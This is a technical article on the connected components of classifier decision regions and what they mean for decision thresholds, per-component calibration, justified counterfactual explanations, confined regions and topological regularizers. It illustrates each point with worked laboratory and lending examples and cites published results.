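A decision threshold selects the inputs whose score is above a chosen value. Changing the threshold can change the number of components in the selected set. For example, suppose a score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 3, falls to 0.6 at x = 5, rises to 0.8 at x = 7 and falls to 0.2 at x = 10, with straight lines in between. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 splits the selected set from one interval into two.

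| Threshold | Selected values of x | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 to 8.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 to 4.33 and 6 to 7.5 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 2.83 to 3.33 | 1 |

Raising the threshold past 0.6, the value at the dip, splits the interval in two, and raising it past 0.8, the value at the lower peak, removes one of the pieces. Lowering the threshold brings that piece back and then merges it with the other. Raising a threshold can never merge two components, because any path that joins two inputs above the higher threshold also joins them above the lower one.

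With two classes, choosing the highest score is the same as requiring more than 50% confidence. A stricter threshold can disconnect a connected class region if confidence dips between two parts of it. Two inputs stay in the same component until the threshold reaches the lowest confidence on the best path between them, which is the path whose lowest confidence is highest. A path search should therefore record the lowest confidence along each path it finds, because any threshold below that value leaves the two inputs connected. Vrabel and colleagues found paths between images on which GoogLeNet's confidence stayed above 99.9%, so a 99.9% threshold would not have separated those images.

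Suppose a lender uses this score and approves applicants who score above 0.7. The lender approves someone at x = 4, rejects the same person at x = 5, and approves them again at x = 6.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve this person at all three values, and with a threshold of 0.85, the lender would reject them at all three. The split also creates two more cut-offs, at x = 4.33 and x = 6, where a small measurement error can reverse the decision.

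Such a pattern can be correct, as it is for the laboratory value. But if the dip comes from sparse or noisy training data, the lender rejects people in the middle for no good reason. The lender can check this by comparing repayment rates in the middle with those on either side. This requires repayment data on people the model would reject, either from loans made before the model was introduced or from a random sample of low-scoring applicants whom the lender approves anyway.

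A higher threshold can even lower accuracy. Suppose the small component in the calibration example has 97% confidence instead of 95%. The average confidence is then 95.1%, the same as the accuracy, so a check that puts all confidences above 90% in one bin shows no calibration error. Raising the threshold from 90% to 96% removes all 950 inputs in the main component and keeps the 50 in the small one. Accuracy among the selected inputs falls from 95.1% to 40%.

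### High confidence far from the data

ReLU networks can also be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, provided no two classes have identical weights within a linear piece. Trained networks nearly always meet this condition.

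The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, all of them convex. A ray can't return to a convex piece after leaving it, so beyond some distance it stays in one piece. There, each score changes at a constant rate along the ray. The score with the highest rate eventually becomes the largest, and its lead over the others grows without limit, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

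The laboratory example shows that a classifier can be very confident far from the data without an extra component. The score for "abnormal" is |x − 5| and the score for "normal" is 2, so the confidence in "abnormal" is 1/(1 + e^(2 − |x − 5|)). This is 73% at x = 8 and 92% at x = 9.5. If someone types 80 instead of 8.0, it is practically 100%. If the input can be any real number, 80 is in the same component as 8, because every value between them is also classified as abnormal. Linear classifiers, whose class regions always have one component, become more confident far away in the same way. An extra component can also lie in the middle of the data, and the classifier's confidence there can be low. It may also extend to infinity, as every component does in the narrow networks that Beise and colleagues studied.

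Dividing the scores by 2 with temperature scaling only makes the top class's lead over the other classes grow half as fast. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the confidence is high.

The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also tested random noise images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they multiplied each image's pixel values by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1. After they moved the values back into the valid range, the network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images. They then trained a network to have low confidence on noise images and on the most confidently classified images near them. This reduced the share of images with more than 95% confidence to 3.4% without increasing the test error. For a network trained on house numbers, the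 same method reduced the share only from 99.9% to 50.2%.

A milder form of this problem occurs in ordinary datasets. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) examined 504 ImageNet models and found that most were more overconfident on images with few close neighbours, even after temperature scaling. Accuracy on these images was 31.67 percentage points lower in the validation set than in the training set, compared with a difference of 0.6 points for images with many close neighbours.

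Checking each component would not catch the typing error, because 80 belongs to a component that may be very accurate on real data. The system needs a separate rule for inputs like this, such as a valid range or a maximum distance from the training data.

### Checking each component

1. Fix the threshold and the input domain. Set aside data that played no part in training the classifier or adjusting its confidences.
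2. Use one half of these data to estimate the components. Run path searches between inputs of the same class, and require the confidence to stay above the threshold along the whole path.
3. Assign the inputs in the other half to these groups by searching for a path to a member of each group.
4. For each group in the second half, record the number of inputs, the mean confidence, the accuracy and a 95% interval for the accuracy. If confidences within a group vary widely, do this separately for high and low confidences.
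5. Flag a group as miscalibrated if its mean confidence lies outside the interval.
6. Abstain, or ask a person to decide, where a group has too few inputs or an input does not connect to any group.
7. Repeat the check after any change to the model, the threshold or the population.

It is better to keep inputs in separate groups when it is unclear whether they belong to the same component, because wrongly merging two components can hide errors. A failed search in step 2 may wrongly split a component, but this only leaves less data per group.

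For step 4, Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact binomial distribution. In the calibration example, it runs from 26% to 55% for the small component and from 97% to 99% for the main one. Both intervals exclude 95%, so the check detects both errors. If the small component had only five test inputs and the classifier got four right, the interval would run from 28% to 99.5%, so the classifier's accuracy on that component could be very low or very high.

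This also gives a minimum group size for step 6. Even if every prediction is right, it takes 59 inputs to show with 95% confidence that a group's accuracy is above 95%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If a component contains 5% of a class's inputs, collecting 59 from it takes about 1,200 test inputs from that class. Checking more groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 groups, using 99.75% confidence intervals instead of 95% ones keeps the chance of any false alarm below about 5%.

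Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested forming groups on one set of data and measuring them on another, and Fawzi and colleagues tested the path searches. Grouping by component, keeping doubtful groups apart and abstaining in small groups are based on reasoning and have not been tested. In a standard image classifier, the searches will probably find one component per class, and the procedure then becomes an ordinary calibration check for each class. The procedure is more likely to find separate groups in small models with few inputs, or in tree ensembles.

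### The relation to multicalibration

A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, where groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that this is possible for any collection of large groups, with a predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. The component check tests multicalibration with components as the groups. The theorem is less helpful here because a component may be small and there may be no simple description of which inputs belong to it.

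The choice of measure can also hide a small component. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which studies classifiers that can abstain, defines a multicalibration error that in effect multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. In the calibration example, this gives 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285 for the main component and 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275 for the small one, so the small component looks slightly less serious. When the errors of two groups cancel, these products are always about equal, however small one group is. To compare groups fairly, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also divides each group's error by the group's share of the data.

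But results for small groups are noisy. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that metrics that ignore the signal-to-noise ratio are mostly noise. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the size of an error from the evidence for it. They measure the evidence by dividing the error by the standard deviation it would have by chance if the classifier were calibrated. In the example, the gap is about 18 standard deviations in the small component, 4 in the main one and 0.15 overall.

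MCGrad uses ensembles of decision trees to find areas where the confidences are wrong, so it does not need predefined groups. It corrects those confidences and repeats the process with the corrected values as an additional input. At Meta, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, on 24 of 27 models in live comparisons. It could correct the confidences in a miscalibrated component if the trees can isolate the component and it contains enough examples, but Tax and colleagues did not test this.

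Two other methods combine local and overall corrections. *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) groups inputs by their learned features and fits a correction for each group, with a penalty for departing from the overall correction. Its gains were most consistent on tabular data. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (Wang, Yu and Ming, 2026) mixes the classifier's confidence with the share of each class among nearby calibration examples.

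In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, estimates from neighbours had a lower average error than the classifier's own confidence for inputs whose true probability was between 35% and 65% (0.097 against 0.107), but a higher one over all inputs (0.106 against 0.094). This is why they do not rely on the neighbours alone. For a small component, this suggests moving the confidence only part of the way towards the observed accuracy, by an amount that depends on how much data there is.

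Ordinary calibration is still a sensible first step. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) report in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that already calibrated models tend to be relatively multicalibrated. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that, on some tasks, methods such as isotonic regression give better multicalibration than reserving part of the data for a separate multicalibration step. But ordinary calibration can't correct errors that cancel at the same confidence, as in the calibration example. There, a local correction would have to lower the small component's confidence from 95% towards 40%. With only two classes, a confidence below 50% also changes the predicted class, so a full correction would remove the component.

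## Explaining decisions when a class has several components

Small components can also make explanations of individual decisions misleading. If an applicant asks why a lender's model rejected her loan application, the lender may answer with a counterfactual explanation, a similar input with a different prediction. In an example from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020), the applicant would have received the loan if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. Such an answer can help her understand the decision, contest it, or apply again successfully.

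Many methods look for the accepted input nearest to the applicant's. If the accepted class has several components, that input may lie in a component with no training examples.

### Advice based on an artefact

Suppose the model uses yearly income and savings. It approves everyone who earns more than €50,000, which matches the lender's past loans. It also approves people who earn between €33,000 and €35,000 and have savings between €4,000 and €5,000, although the training data contain nobody like this. It refuses an applicant with an income of €32,000 and savings of €4,500. The nearest accepted input has an income of €33,000, so she is told to earn €1,000 more.

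This is true of the model but has no basis in the lender's experience. If her income rises by €4,000 instead of €1,000, the model refuses her again. The small component may also disappear when the lender retrains the model. If she gets the loan, she may be unable to repay it. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) warn of this risk in *FACE*, noting that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse.

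### Justified counterfactuals

Laugel and colleagues proposed a criterion that excludes such advice. They call a counterfactual e justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly predicted training example a of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. Formally, for a classifier f, there must be a continuous function h from [0, 1] to the input domain with h(0) = a, h(1) = e and f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t.

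A counterfactual is justified exactly when its component contains a correctly predicted training example. The counterfactual with an income of €33,000 fails this test. One with an income just above €50,000 passes, so the justified advice is to earn about €18,000 more.

The criterion relies on the training labels, which Laugel (2020), in *Local Post-hoc Interpretability for Black-box Classifiers*, explicitly assumes are correct. In the earlier example, where a normal laboratory value of 5 was recorded as abnormal, any counterfactual in the small abnormal interval around it would count as justified. A nearest-neighbour rule never has unjustified counterfactuals, because every cell contains its own training example. Logistic regression has none either, because each of its class regions has one component. A classifier that fits all the label noise and one that is too simple to fit any of it can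 therefore both satisfy the criterion perfectly.

When only the model's predictions are available, nobody can check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of inputs from e to a. All inputs in the chain must have the same predicted class, and each must be less than ε from the next. The inputs in between need not be training examples.

### Local Risk Assessment

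To find out how often unjustified counterfactuals occur near an input x, Laugel and colleagues use a procedure called Local Risk Assessment:

1. Find a₀, the nearest correctly predicted training example of another class, and take the ball around x that reaches as far as a₀.
2. Classify n random points from this ball and keep those with the class of a₀. These are the candidate counterfactuals.
3. Group the candidates by linking points less than ε apart. The group linked to a₀ is justified.
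4. If other groups remain, sample the surrounding shell as far as the next correctly predicted training example of that class. Link the new points to the existing groups. A group that reaches a training example is justified.
5. Repeat step 4 until every remaining group has stopped growing or no training examples are left. The remaining groups are unjustified.

They trained random forests of 200 trees on four datasets, and a support vector classifier on one of them, the Boston house prices. They then ran the procedure on the 30% of inputs held out for testing. Where at least a quarter of the candidates were unjustified, they also generated counterfactuals with three existing methods. Growing Spheres searches for the nearest counterfactual, HCLS for the most confident one within a maximum distance, and LORE for one that changes few features.

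| Data and classifier | Inputs with unjustified candidates nearby | Average share of unjustified candidates | Unjustified results, Growing Spheres | Unjustified results, HCLS | Unjustified results, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris flowers, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 37% | 37% | 30% |
| half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 7.0% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| house prices, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 16% | 14% | 0% |
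| house prices, support vector | 29% | 6.1% | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| criminal recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 6% | 6% | 2% |

The last three columns cover only the high-risk inputs. The 0.05% average for iris may be a misprint, since it is hard to reconcile with iris having any high-risk inputs.

Even for high-risk inputs, most counterfactuals were justified, but a user can't tell which ones. On the house-price data, the forest had more than twice as many affected inputs as the support vector classifier. A follow-up, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), confirms that the learning algorithm strongly affects the risk. It also finds that accepting counterfactuals farther from the input can reduce the risk, so the nearest counterfactual is not always the most useful.

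The first column also depends on how far the procedure searches. An input far from other classes has a larger ball around it, which is more likely to contain a pocket.

### How the step length affects the result

If ε is too large, a chain can jump over another class. In the earlier laboratory example, suppose no training point lies in the unwanted abnormal interval from 4.95 to 5.05. The nearest other abnormal values are just above 7, about 1.95 away from 5.05. With ε = 2, one step connects the two, so a counterfactual of 5.05 wrongly counts as justified. An ε of 0.5 avoids this error, but it is too small if the sampled points are 0.6 apart. Even the values above 7 then can't be connected to one another, and justified counterfactuals fail the test.

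Laugel and colleagues set ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. A single isolated point can make this value far too large, so they run the procedure several times. The main remaining choice is n, the number of points. If n is too small, the sample may miss a pocket. They recommend making n large enough that adding more points barely changes the measured risk.

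This approach doesn't work for images. In a ball with 784 dimensions, two random points are typically about 1.4 radii apart, and even the nearest of 1,000 points is about 1.3 radii away, so any step long enough to link neighbours would link almost all the points. Laugel and colleagues designed the procedure for data with few features and leave high-dimensional data to future work. Unordered categories, such as occupation, are also a problem because no continuous path connects them.

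### Why connection is not enough for images

Path searches in image classifiers suggest that most classes have one large component. If so, nearly every counterfactual image is justified, including adversarial examples. All the MNIST adversarial examples that Laugel tested counted as justified, though Laugel points out that the criterion was never meant to detect adversarial examples.

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are hard to separate because the calculation that Szegedy and colleagues used to find adversarial examples can also produce counterfactuals. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent.

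Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples, which must be misclassified but need not be as close as possible to the original input, from counterfactuals, which must be as close as possible, whatever their true class. For example, a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has fools the model without changing anything about herself.

We could exclude adversarial images by requiring every point on the path to be a realistic input. When an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until the network predicts "ostrich", the path from the altered photograph to one of a real ostrich typically runs through blends of the two, which no camera would produce. But this restriction can split a connected class region, and nobody has a formula for which images are realistic.

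A limit on the length of the path is easier to apply. It works best for data with few features, where there is often an accepted person with similar values. In pixel space, even two ordinary photographs of ostriches are far apart, so a strict limit would also exclude genuine examples.

In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) measure a counterfactual's closeness to the training data separately from its connectedness to that data. Their measure of closeness is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly predicted training example of its class, divided by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one iris flower, this ratio was 0.82 for the counterfactual from Growing Spheres and 12.98 for the one from HCLS, which was far from any data. With another classifier, 17.8% of the counterfactuals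 were not connected to a training example. Both checks are necessary, because a counterfactual can be close to a training example but separated from it by a thin strip of another class.

### Routes through real data

A justified counterfactual may still be out of reach. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary, which may require learning new skills first. Their method, FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), therefore looks for a route from the applicant to an accepted person through other people in the data:

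1. Connect two training examples if they are close together and a person could change from one to the other. For example, nobody can become younger.
2. Give each connection a cost, which is its length multiplied by −log(p), where p is the estimated density of the data at its midpoint.
3. Choose as possible destinations the examples that the model accepts with enough confidence and that lie in sufficiently dense areas.
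4. Find the cheapest route to any of them.

The weighting favours detours through well-populated areas. One step of length 1 through an area with p = 0.01 has a weight of 4.6, while three steps of that length through areas with p = 0.5 have a total weight of 2.1.

A FACE route starts at the refused applicant and has to cross the decision boundary, whereas the path in the definition of justification starts at the counterfactual and must not cross it. Every FACE destination is a training example, so FACE can't recommend a point in a component that contains no training examples. But FACE doesn't check whether the destination's recorded label agrees with the prediction, so it can recommend the situation of someone the model accepts by mistake.

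Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data and on MNIST, where it found a route from a 0 to an 8 through gradually changing zeros. On the artificial data, strict settings gave no counterfactual, somewhat looser ones gave a good one, and very loose ones gave a bad one. Finding no route under strict settings is therefore useful information, and a lender should not automatically loosen the settings until an answer appears.

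FACE estimates the density only at the midpoint of each step, so a long step may cross an empty area. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) samples several points along each step. Its strict version requires enough density at every point, while its looser one requires only a high enough average and can therefore accept a step across a short gap. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) treats the route as a continuous curve and adds up the negative log-likelihood along its length.

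One route shows only one way to be accepted. If the accepted class has a component for people with high incomes and another for people with large savings, the nearest example may suit one applicant but not another. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, therefore sample many alternatives. They start from a probability distribution of favourable outcomes, p⁺(x), and multiply it by

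e^(−δ·D − ν·m),

where D is the total size of the changes, m is the number of changed features, and δ and ν set how much each matters. With δ = ν = 1, an outcome that requires one change of size 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an equally common outcome that requires two changes of size 1.

Sabu and colleagues discard outcomes that the applicant can't reach or the model would reject, then group the rest and show one example from each group. The method doesn't look for paths between groups, so the groups are not necessarily components. In tests on three tabular datasets, it found at least one feasible option for every applicant.

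### When no permitted change helps

Some people can't obtain a different decision at all. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) mentions a British model for allocating donor livers that excluded all young patients, however ill they were. The paper defines an action set for each person, which contains every permitted change to their features. A person has a fixed prediction if no change in the set leads to the desired outcome. A confined region is an area of input space where everyone has a fixed prediction, and a responsive region is one where no one does.

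A confined region can be part of a larger component. Suppose a lender gives each applicant 0 to 5 points for income, subtracts the number of dependants, and approves totals of 3 or more. An applicant with three dependants can reach at most 2 points, so no pay rise will help. Yet if we treat both features as continuous, the refused and accepted classes each have one component. A path leads from this applicant to an approval, but it requires having fewer dependants, which the action set excludes.

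Even an applicant in a small, isolated component of the refused class may need only a slight pay rise to get a loan. Such an applicant is not confined, because isolation means only that no path within the refused class connects the component to the rest of that class, and permitted changes can still lead out of the class.

Lawless and colleagues' method, ReVer, searches for the largest confined box, an area with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. To prove that a box is confined, it uses Farkas' lemma, which says that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when adding non-negative multiples of them gives a contradiction. In the example, let i be the income points after any permitted change and n the number of dependants. An approval for someone with at least three dependants would require

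i ≤ 5, −n ≤ −3 and −i + n ≤ −3.

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so everyone with three or more dependants is confined.

Lawless and colleagues trained logistic regression models on two credit datasets and one for detecting Twitter bots. They divided each population into groups by features that people can't change, such as age and gender. The table compares ReVer's results with the errors of a simpler check, which looks only at the training examples in each group.

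| Dataset | Groups | Responsive | Confined | Simple check wrongly reports "responsive" | Simple check wrongly reports "confined" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| home-equity credit | 155 | 54.2% | 0% | 37.4% | 0.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 715 | 60.1% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.1% |
| Twitter bots | 20 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The simple check missed people with fixed predictions in more than a third of the home-equity groups because those people weren't in the training data. ReVer avoids this by checking every possible person in a group, and it took less than five seconds on average.

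ReVer also works without data about individuals. Lawless and colleagues applied it to Pennsylvania's sentencing risk tool, which adds up points for 37 features and classifies anyone with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. They allowed every feature except age and gender to change, including criminal history, and ReVer still found two groups that can never be low-risk. Lawless and colleagues give men aged 21 to 25 as an example of a confined region.

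ReVer works only for linear classifiers. Their class regions always have one component, so all the confinement it found occurred in connected regions. Lawless and colleagues expect tree ensembles to need new algorithms, because the calculation would become too large.

### Explanations that blend different reasons

Many explanations summarise a whole class. A prototype is one typical example, an attribution measures how strongly each feature affects the score, and a surrogate is a simple model that approximates the classifier. All three can fail if examples belong to the class for different reasons. The table shows this for the abnormal laboratory values, which are spread evenly from 0 to 3 and from 7 to 10, with the score |x − 5|.

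| Explanation | Low values only | High values only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| average value as prototype | 1.5 | 8.5 | 5, which is normal |
| average effect of raising x by 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| slope of a linear surrogate | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In both the combined attribution and the surrogate, x appears not to matter, although it is the only feature. Averaging the absolute effects gives 1, which shows that x matters but not in which direction. Using a real example as the prototype avoids the impossible typical value of 5, but leaves out either the low or the high values.

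Explaining each component separately solves the problem here, but inputs within one component can also be assigned to the class for different reasons. In the earlier example, where a single blue region surrounds a red block, moving left makes "blue" more likely on one side of the block and less likely on the other, so the average effect is still close to zero. It makes sense to compare attributions within each component before averaging them.

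A local surrogate approximates the classifier only near one input. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) shows that the choice of neighbourhood strongly affects how well the surrogate describes the nearby boundary. For a laboratory value of 8, a neighbourhood from 6 to 10 contains only the cut-off at 7, so a linear surrogate correctly shows that higher values are more abnormal. A neighbourhood that also includes the cut-off at 3 mixes in the opposite effect, because raising the value past 3 changes the class from abnormal to normal.

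For one input in the half-moons data, Laugel measured how complex a surrogate had to be as the neighbourhood around the input grew. A linear surrogate was accurate enough within a radius of 0.26. At radii of 0.30, 0.51 and 0.94, the same accuracy required decision trees with 7, 19 and 31 nodes. A small neighbourhood is also risky, because the nearest boundary may belong to a pocket with no training examples.

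A correct explanation of a decision can be incomplete. In an example from *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020), a bank tells a woman earning €50,000 that she would have received a loan with an income of €100,000. This is true, but she would also have received it with her actual income if she had been a man. By choosing which counterfactual to report, the bank can conceal discrimination. Asher and colleagues therefore require an explanation to include a counterfactual for every prejudicial factor that affects the decision.

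They also count how often the decision changes as more facts are added. For example, an income of €100,000 leads to approval, a fraud conviction reverses it, and a successful appeal against the conviction may restore it. Many reversals indicate that a short explanation will leave out important conditions and that the region around the applicant is not convex, but they don't show that the region is disconnected.

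### Explanations that cover a whole area

Logic-based explanations can guarantee the prediction for every input in an area. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* defines such an explanation as a formula that is true only for inputs of one class. For the laboratory values, "x is above 7" is a valid explanation of "abnormal" that covers one of the two components, while "x is below 3 or above 7" covers both.

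The method starts from a single input, such as x = 8. A program proves that the statement "x equals 8" contradicts the statement "the network does not predict 'abnormal'". It then extracts a more general statement about the input from the proof, such as "x is above 7". This statement, called a Craig interpolant, follows from the first statement and still contradicts the second. Starting from x = 2 can give "x is below 3", and users can combine the two formulas.

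These formulas can also express relationships between features, which explanations that give each feature a separate range can't do. For example, one explanation for a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features combined age and cholesterol.

The guarantee may cover very little. One variant of the method always returned only the original input. Another took 0.04 seconds to produce each formula for the heart-attack network, and the formulas averaged 51 comparisons. Shortening them to about four took 17 seconds. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden units, the formulas had 209 comparisons, too many for most people to follow, and attempts to shorten them exceeded the two-hour limit.

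Such a formula can also prove that a counterfactual is justified. If the formula describes a convex area that contains both the counterfactual and a correctly predicted training example, the straight line between them stays within the class. Unlike a chain, this proof doesn't depend on a step length.

### Questions to ask of an explanation

1. Does the explanation concern one input, an area or a whole class? If it concerns a class, ask for separate results for each component or group of similar inputs.
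2. Which correctly predicted training example is connected to the counterfactual, and how did somebody check the connection? Look at the example, since its label may be wrong.
3. Does the path stay among realistic inputs, and is the counterfactual about as close to real examples as they are to one another?
4. Does the advice still work if the person slightly exceeds it, or after the lender retrains the model or changes the decision threshold?
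5. Can this person make the suggested changes? If no permitted change would help, the explanation should say so.
6. Which other changes would have reversed the decision? Include protected characteristics such as gender, even though the person can't act on them.
7. Which parts of the explanation have a proof, and which rest on a sample of inputs?

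## Removing unwanted components and keeping needed ones

Removing a component from a class region harms the classifier if the class needs that component. In the laboratory example, a classifier that must treat "abnormal" as a single range misclassifies at least 30% of the values. With more input dimensions, a network can connect the two parts of a class without such errors, but the connection may pass through images of another class, as in the experiment with rotated digits.

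### Deciding whether a class needs a component

Domain knowledge is the best starting point for deciding which components to keep. A doctor can explain why low and high haemoglobin are both harmful, but a lender has no reason to approve an income of €34,000 and refuse one of €36,000.

Data not used in training provide a second check. In the calibration example, the classifier was right on only 40% of the held-out inputs in the small component. With two classes, reassigning the component to the other class would raise that to 60%. But there are so few inputs that the true accuracy could still be above half, so it is worth collecting more data before removing the component. If the component predicts illness, and missing an illness is much worse than a false alarm, it may be worth keeping even at 40% accuracy.

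If no held-out inputs fall in the component, accuracy can't show whether to remove or keep it, and abstaining there is safer than choosing either label.

Standard image classifiers may have no unwanted components to remove, since Swaminathan and Akgün found no sign of separate components or large holes around the ImageNet images they tested. The remedies below matter most for small models and for data with few features.

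### Penalising weak parts of the decision boundary

*A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2018) proposes adding a penalty to the training loss of a two-class classifier. The classifier's score f is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero on the decision boundary, which may have several separate pieces. The robustness of a piece is the size of the smallest change in f that would remove it, measured by the largest change at any input.

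In their example in the plane, the boundary consists of a U-shaped curve and two loops. The left loop exists because of only four training examples. The score is negative inside it, with a minimum of −0.55, and positive just outside. There are two ways to remove this loop:

- Raise all the scores inside the loop above zero, which takes a change of 0.55.
- Lower the scores along a path that joins the inside of the loop to the negative region beyond the U-shaped curve. On the easiest path, the highest score is 0.21, so this takes a change of 0.21.

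The left loop therefore has a robustness of 0.21 and the right loop has 0.83. The penalty adds up the squared robustness of every piece except the most robust one, because a boundary needs at least one piece. Here the penalty is 0.21² + 0.83² = 0.73.

One update works as follows:

1. Calculate f at a set of points and add the points in order of increasing score, as if water were rising over a landscape. Record where separate pools appear and where they meet. Repeat this with the sign of f reversed.
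2. For each piece of the boundary, find the point whose score determines its robustness. For the left loop, this is the highest point on the easiest path.
3. Calculate how fast the squared robustness changes with that score. The rate is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 for the left loop and 1.66 for the right one.
4. Change the classifier's weights to move these scores towards zero while also reducing the ordinary training loss. If the scores could move freely, a step size of 0.1 would lower the left loop's score from 0.21 to 0.168.

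The classifier then has slightly different scores, so the next update starts again from step 1.

Because of the squares, the penalty pushes about four times as hard on the right loop as on the left. It relies on the training data to keep well-supported pieces. *Persistence-based topological optimization* (Carrière, Ike and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without squares, which pushes equally on all pieces, so the weakest should disappear first.

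Both versions of the penalty also act on components that the class needs. For the laboratory score |x − 5| − 2, the boundary consists of the points 3 and 7, and the penalty raises the score at 5 from −2 towards zero. Only the normal training examples between 3 and 7 prevent this from joining the two abnormal ranges.

Removing a piece of the boundary doesn't necessarily correct any predictions. The smaller change that removes the left loop connects its inside to a larger region of the same class, so the pocket becomes a bulge in that region and every input inside keeps its class. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) points out that the usual topological methods can't detect such bulges, which outliers in the training data can also cause directly.

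### Results of the penalty

Chen and colleagues tested the penalty with kernel logistic regression, which scores an input by its similarity to each training example. They used 14 datasets with 106 to 1,092 examples and 2 to 166 features. On 11 datasets, the classifier had a lower error rate with this penalty than with ordinary penalties on its weights. Its error rate was equal on two datasets and higher on one. The table shows six of the 14 datasets.

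| Dataset | Examples | Error, ordinary penalties | Error, topological penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| half-moons, correct labels | 1,000 | 17.80% | 17.60% |
| half-moons, 20% of training labels changed | 1,000 | 19.50% | 19.40% |
| votes in Congress | 435 | 4.12% | 4.58% |
| molecular biology | 106 | 19.10% | 12.62% |
| kidney cancer | 243 | 31.38% | 26.81% |
| brain scans | 1,092 | 34.07% | 33.24% |

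The two large gains, in molecular biology and kidney cancer, amount to only about 7 and 11 examples. When some labels were wrong, where one would expect the most spurious pockets, the gain was at most 0.3 percentage points. With 20% of the labels wrong, the penalty did much better than two methods that smooth the boundary, which had error rates of about 30%, but hardly better than ordinary penalties. These results are error rates, so they don't show how many components the penalty removed.

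The method is hard to apply to data with many features. With two features, Chen and colleagues calculated the score on a grid of 300 × 300 points, but the same spacing with ten features would require about 6 × 10²⁴ points. For such data they used only the training examples, each linked to its three nearest neighbours. The penalty then doesn't detect pockets that contain no training examples, although such pockets cause the unjustified counterfactuals described earlier. A link can also cross a thin strip of another class.

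Each update also acts on very few points. Carrière and colleagues tried to change a three-dimensional shape made of 35,947 points using random samples of 100. Ordinary updates moved about four points at a time and had no visible effect after 200 rounds. Extending each movement smoothly to the surrounding points solved the problem, but this test did not involve a classifier. *Towards Scalable Topological Regularizers* (Wong, Lee and Yan, 2025) also uses many small samples to reduce computation. Its penalty compares distributions of a network's internal features and does not control class regions.

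### Networks with connected regions by construction

Sapkota and Bhattarai (2021), in *Input Invex Neural Network*, build the constraint into the classifier. They use invex functions, which have a slope of zero only at a global minimum, and assign one class to the inputs where the function is below a threshold. This region is not simply connected for every invex function, although they state that it is. For example, (1 − x₁²)·e^(x₂) has no point with zero slope, but it is below a threshold of zero in two separate areas, x₁ < −1 and x₁ > 1. Their two constructions avoid this problem by adding conditions.

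The first construction chooses a centre c and requires the function g to rise along every straight line away from it:

∇g(x) · (x − c) > 0 for every x other than c.

If an input is below the threshold, so is every point between it and the centre. The region is therefore star-shaped and so simply connected. Sapkota and Bhattarai enforce the condition with a penalty during training, so it is not guaranteed to hold everywhere. On handwritten digits, it held for nearly all training and test images. But when they added a million random points to the check, one network for the digit 8 met the condition at only 6.5% of the points. A star shape can also be too simple for the data. On two interlocking spirals, this construction reached 96.25% accuracy, and adding a second function on top of the first raised this to 100%.

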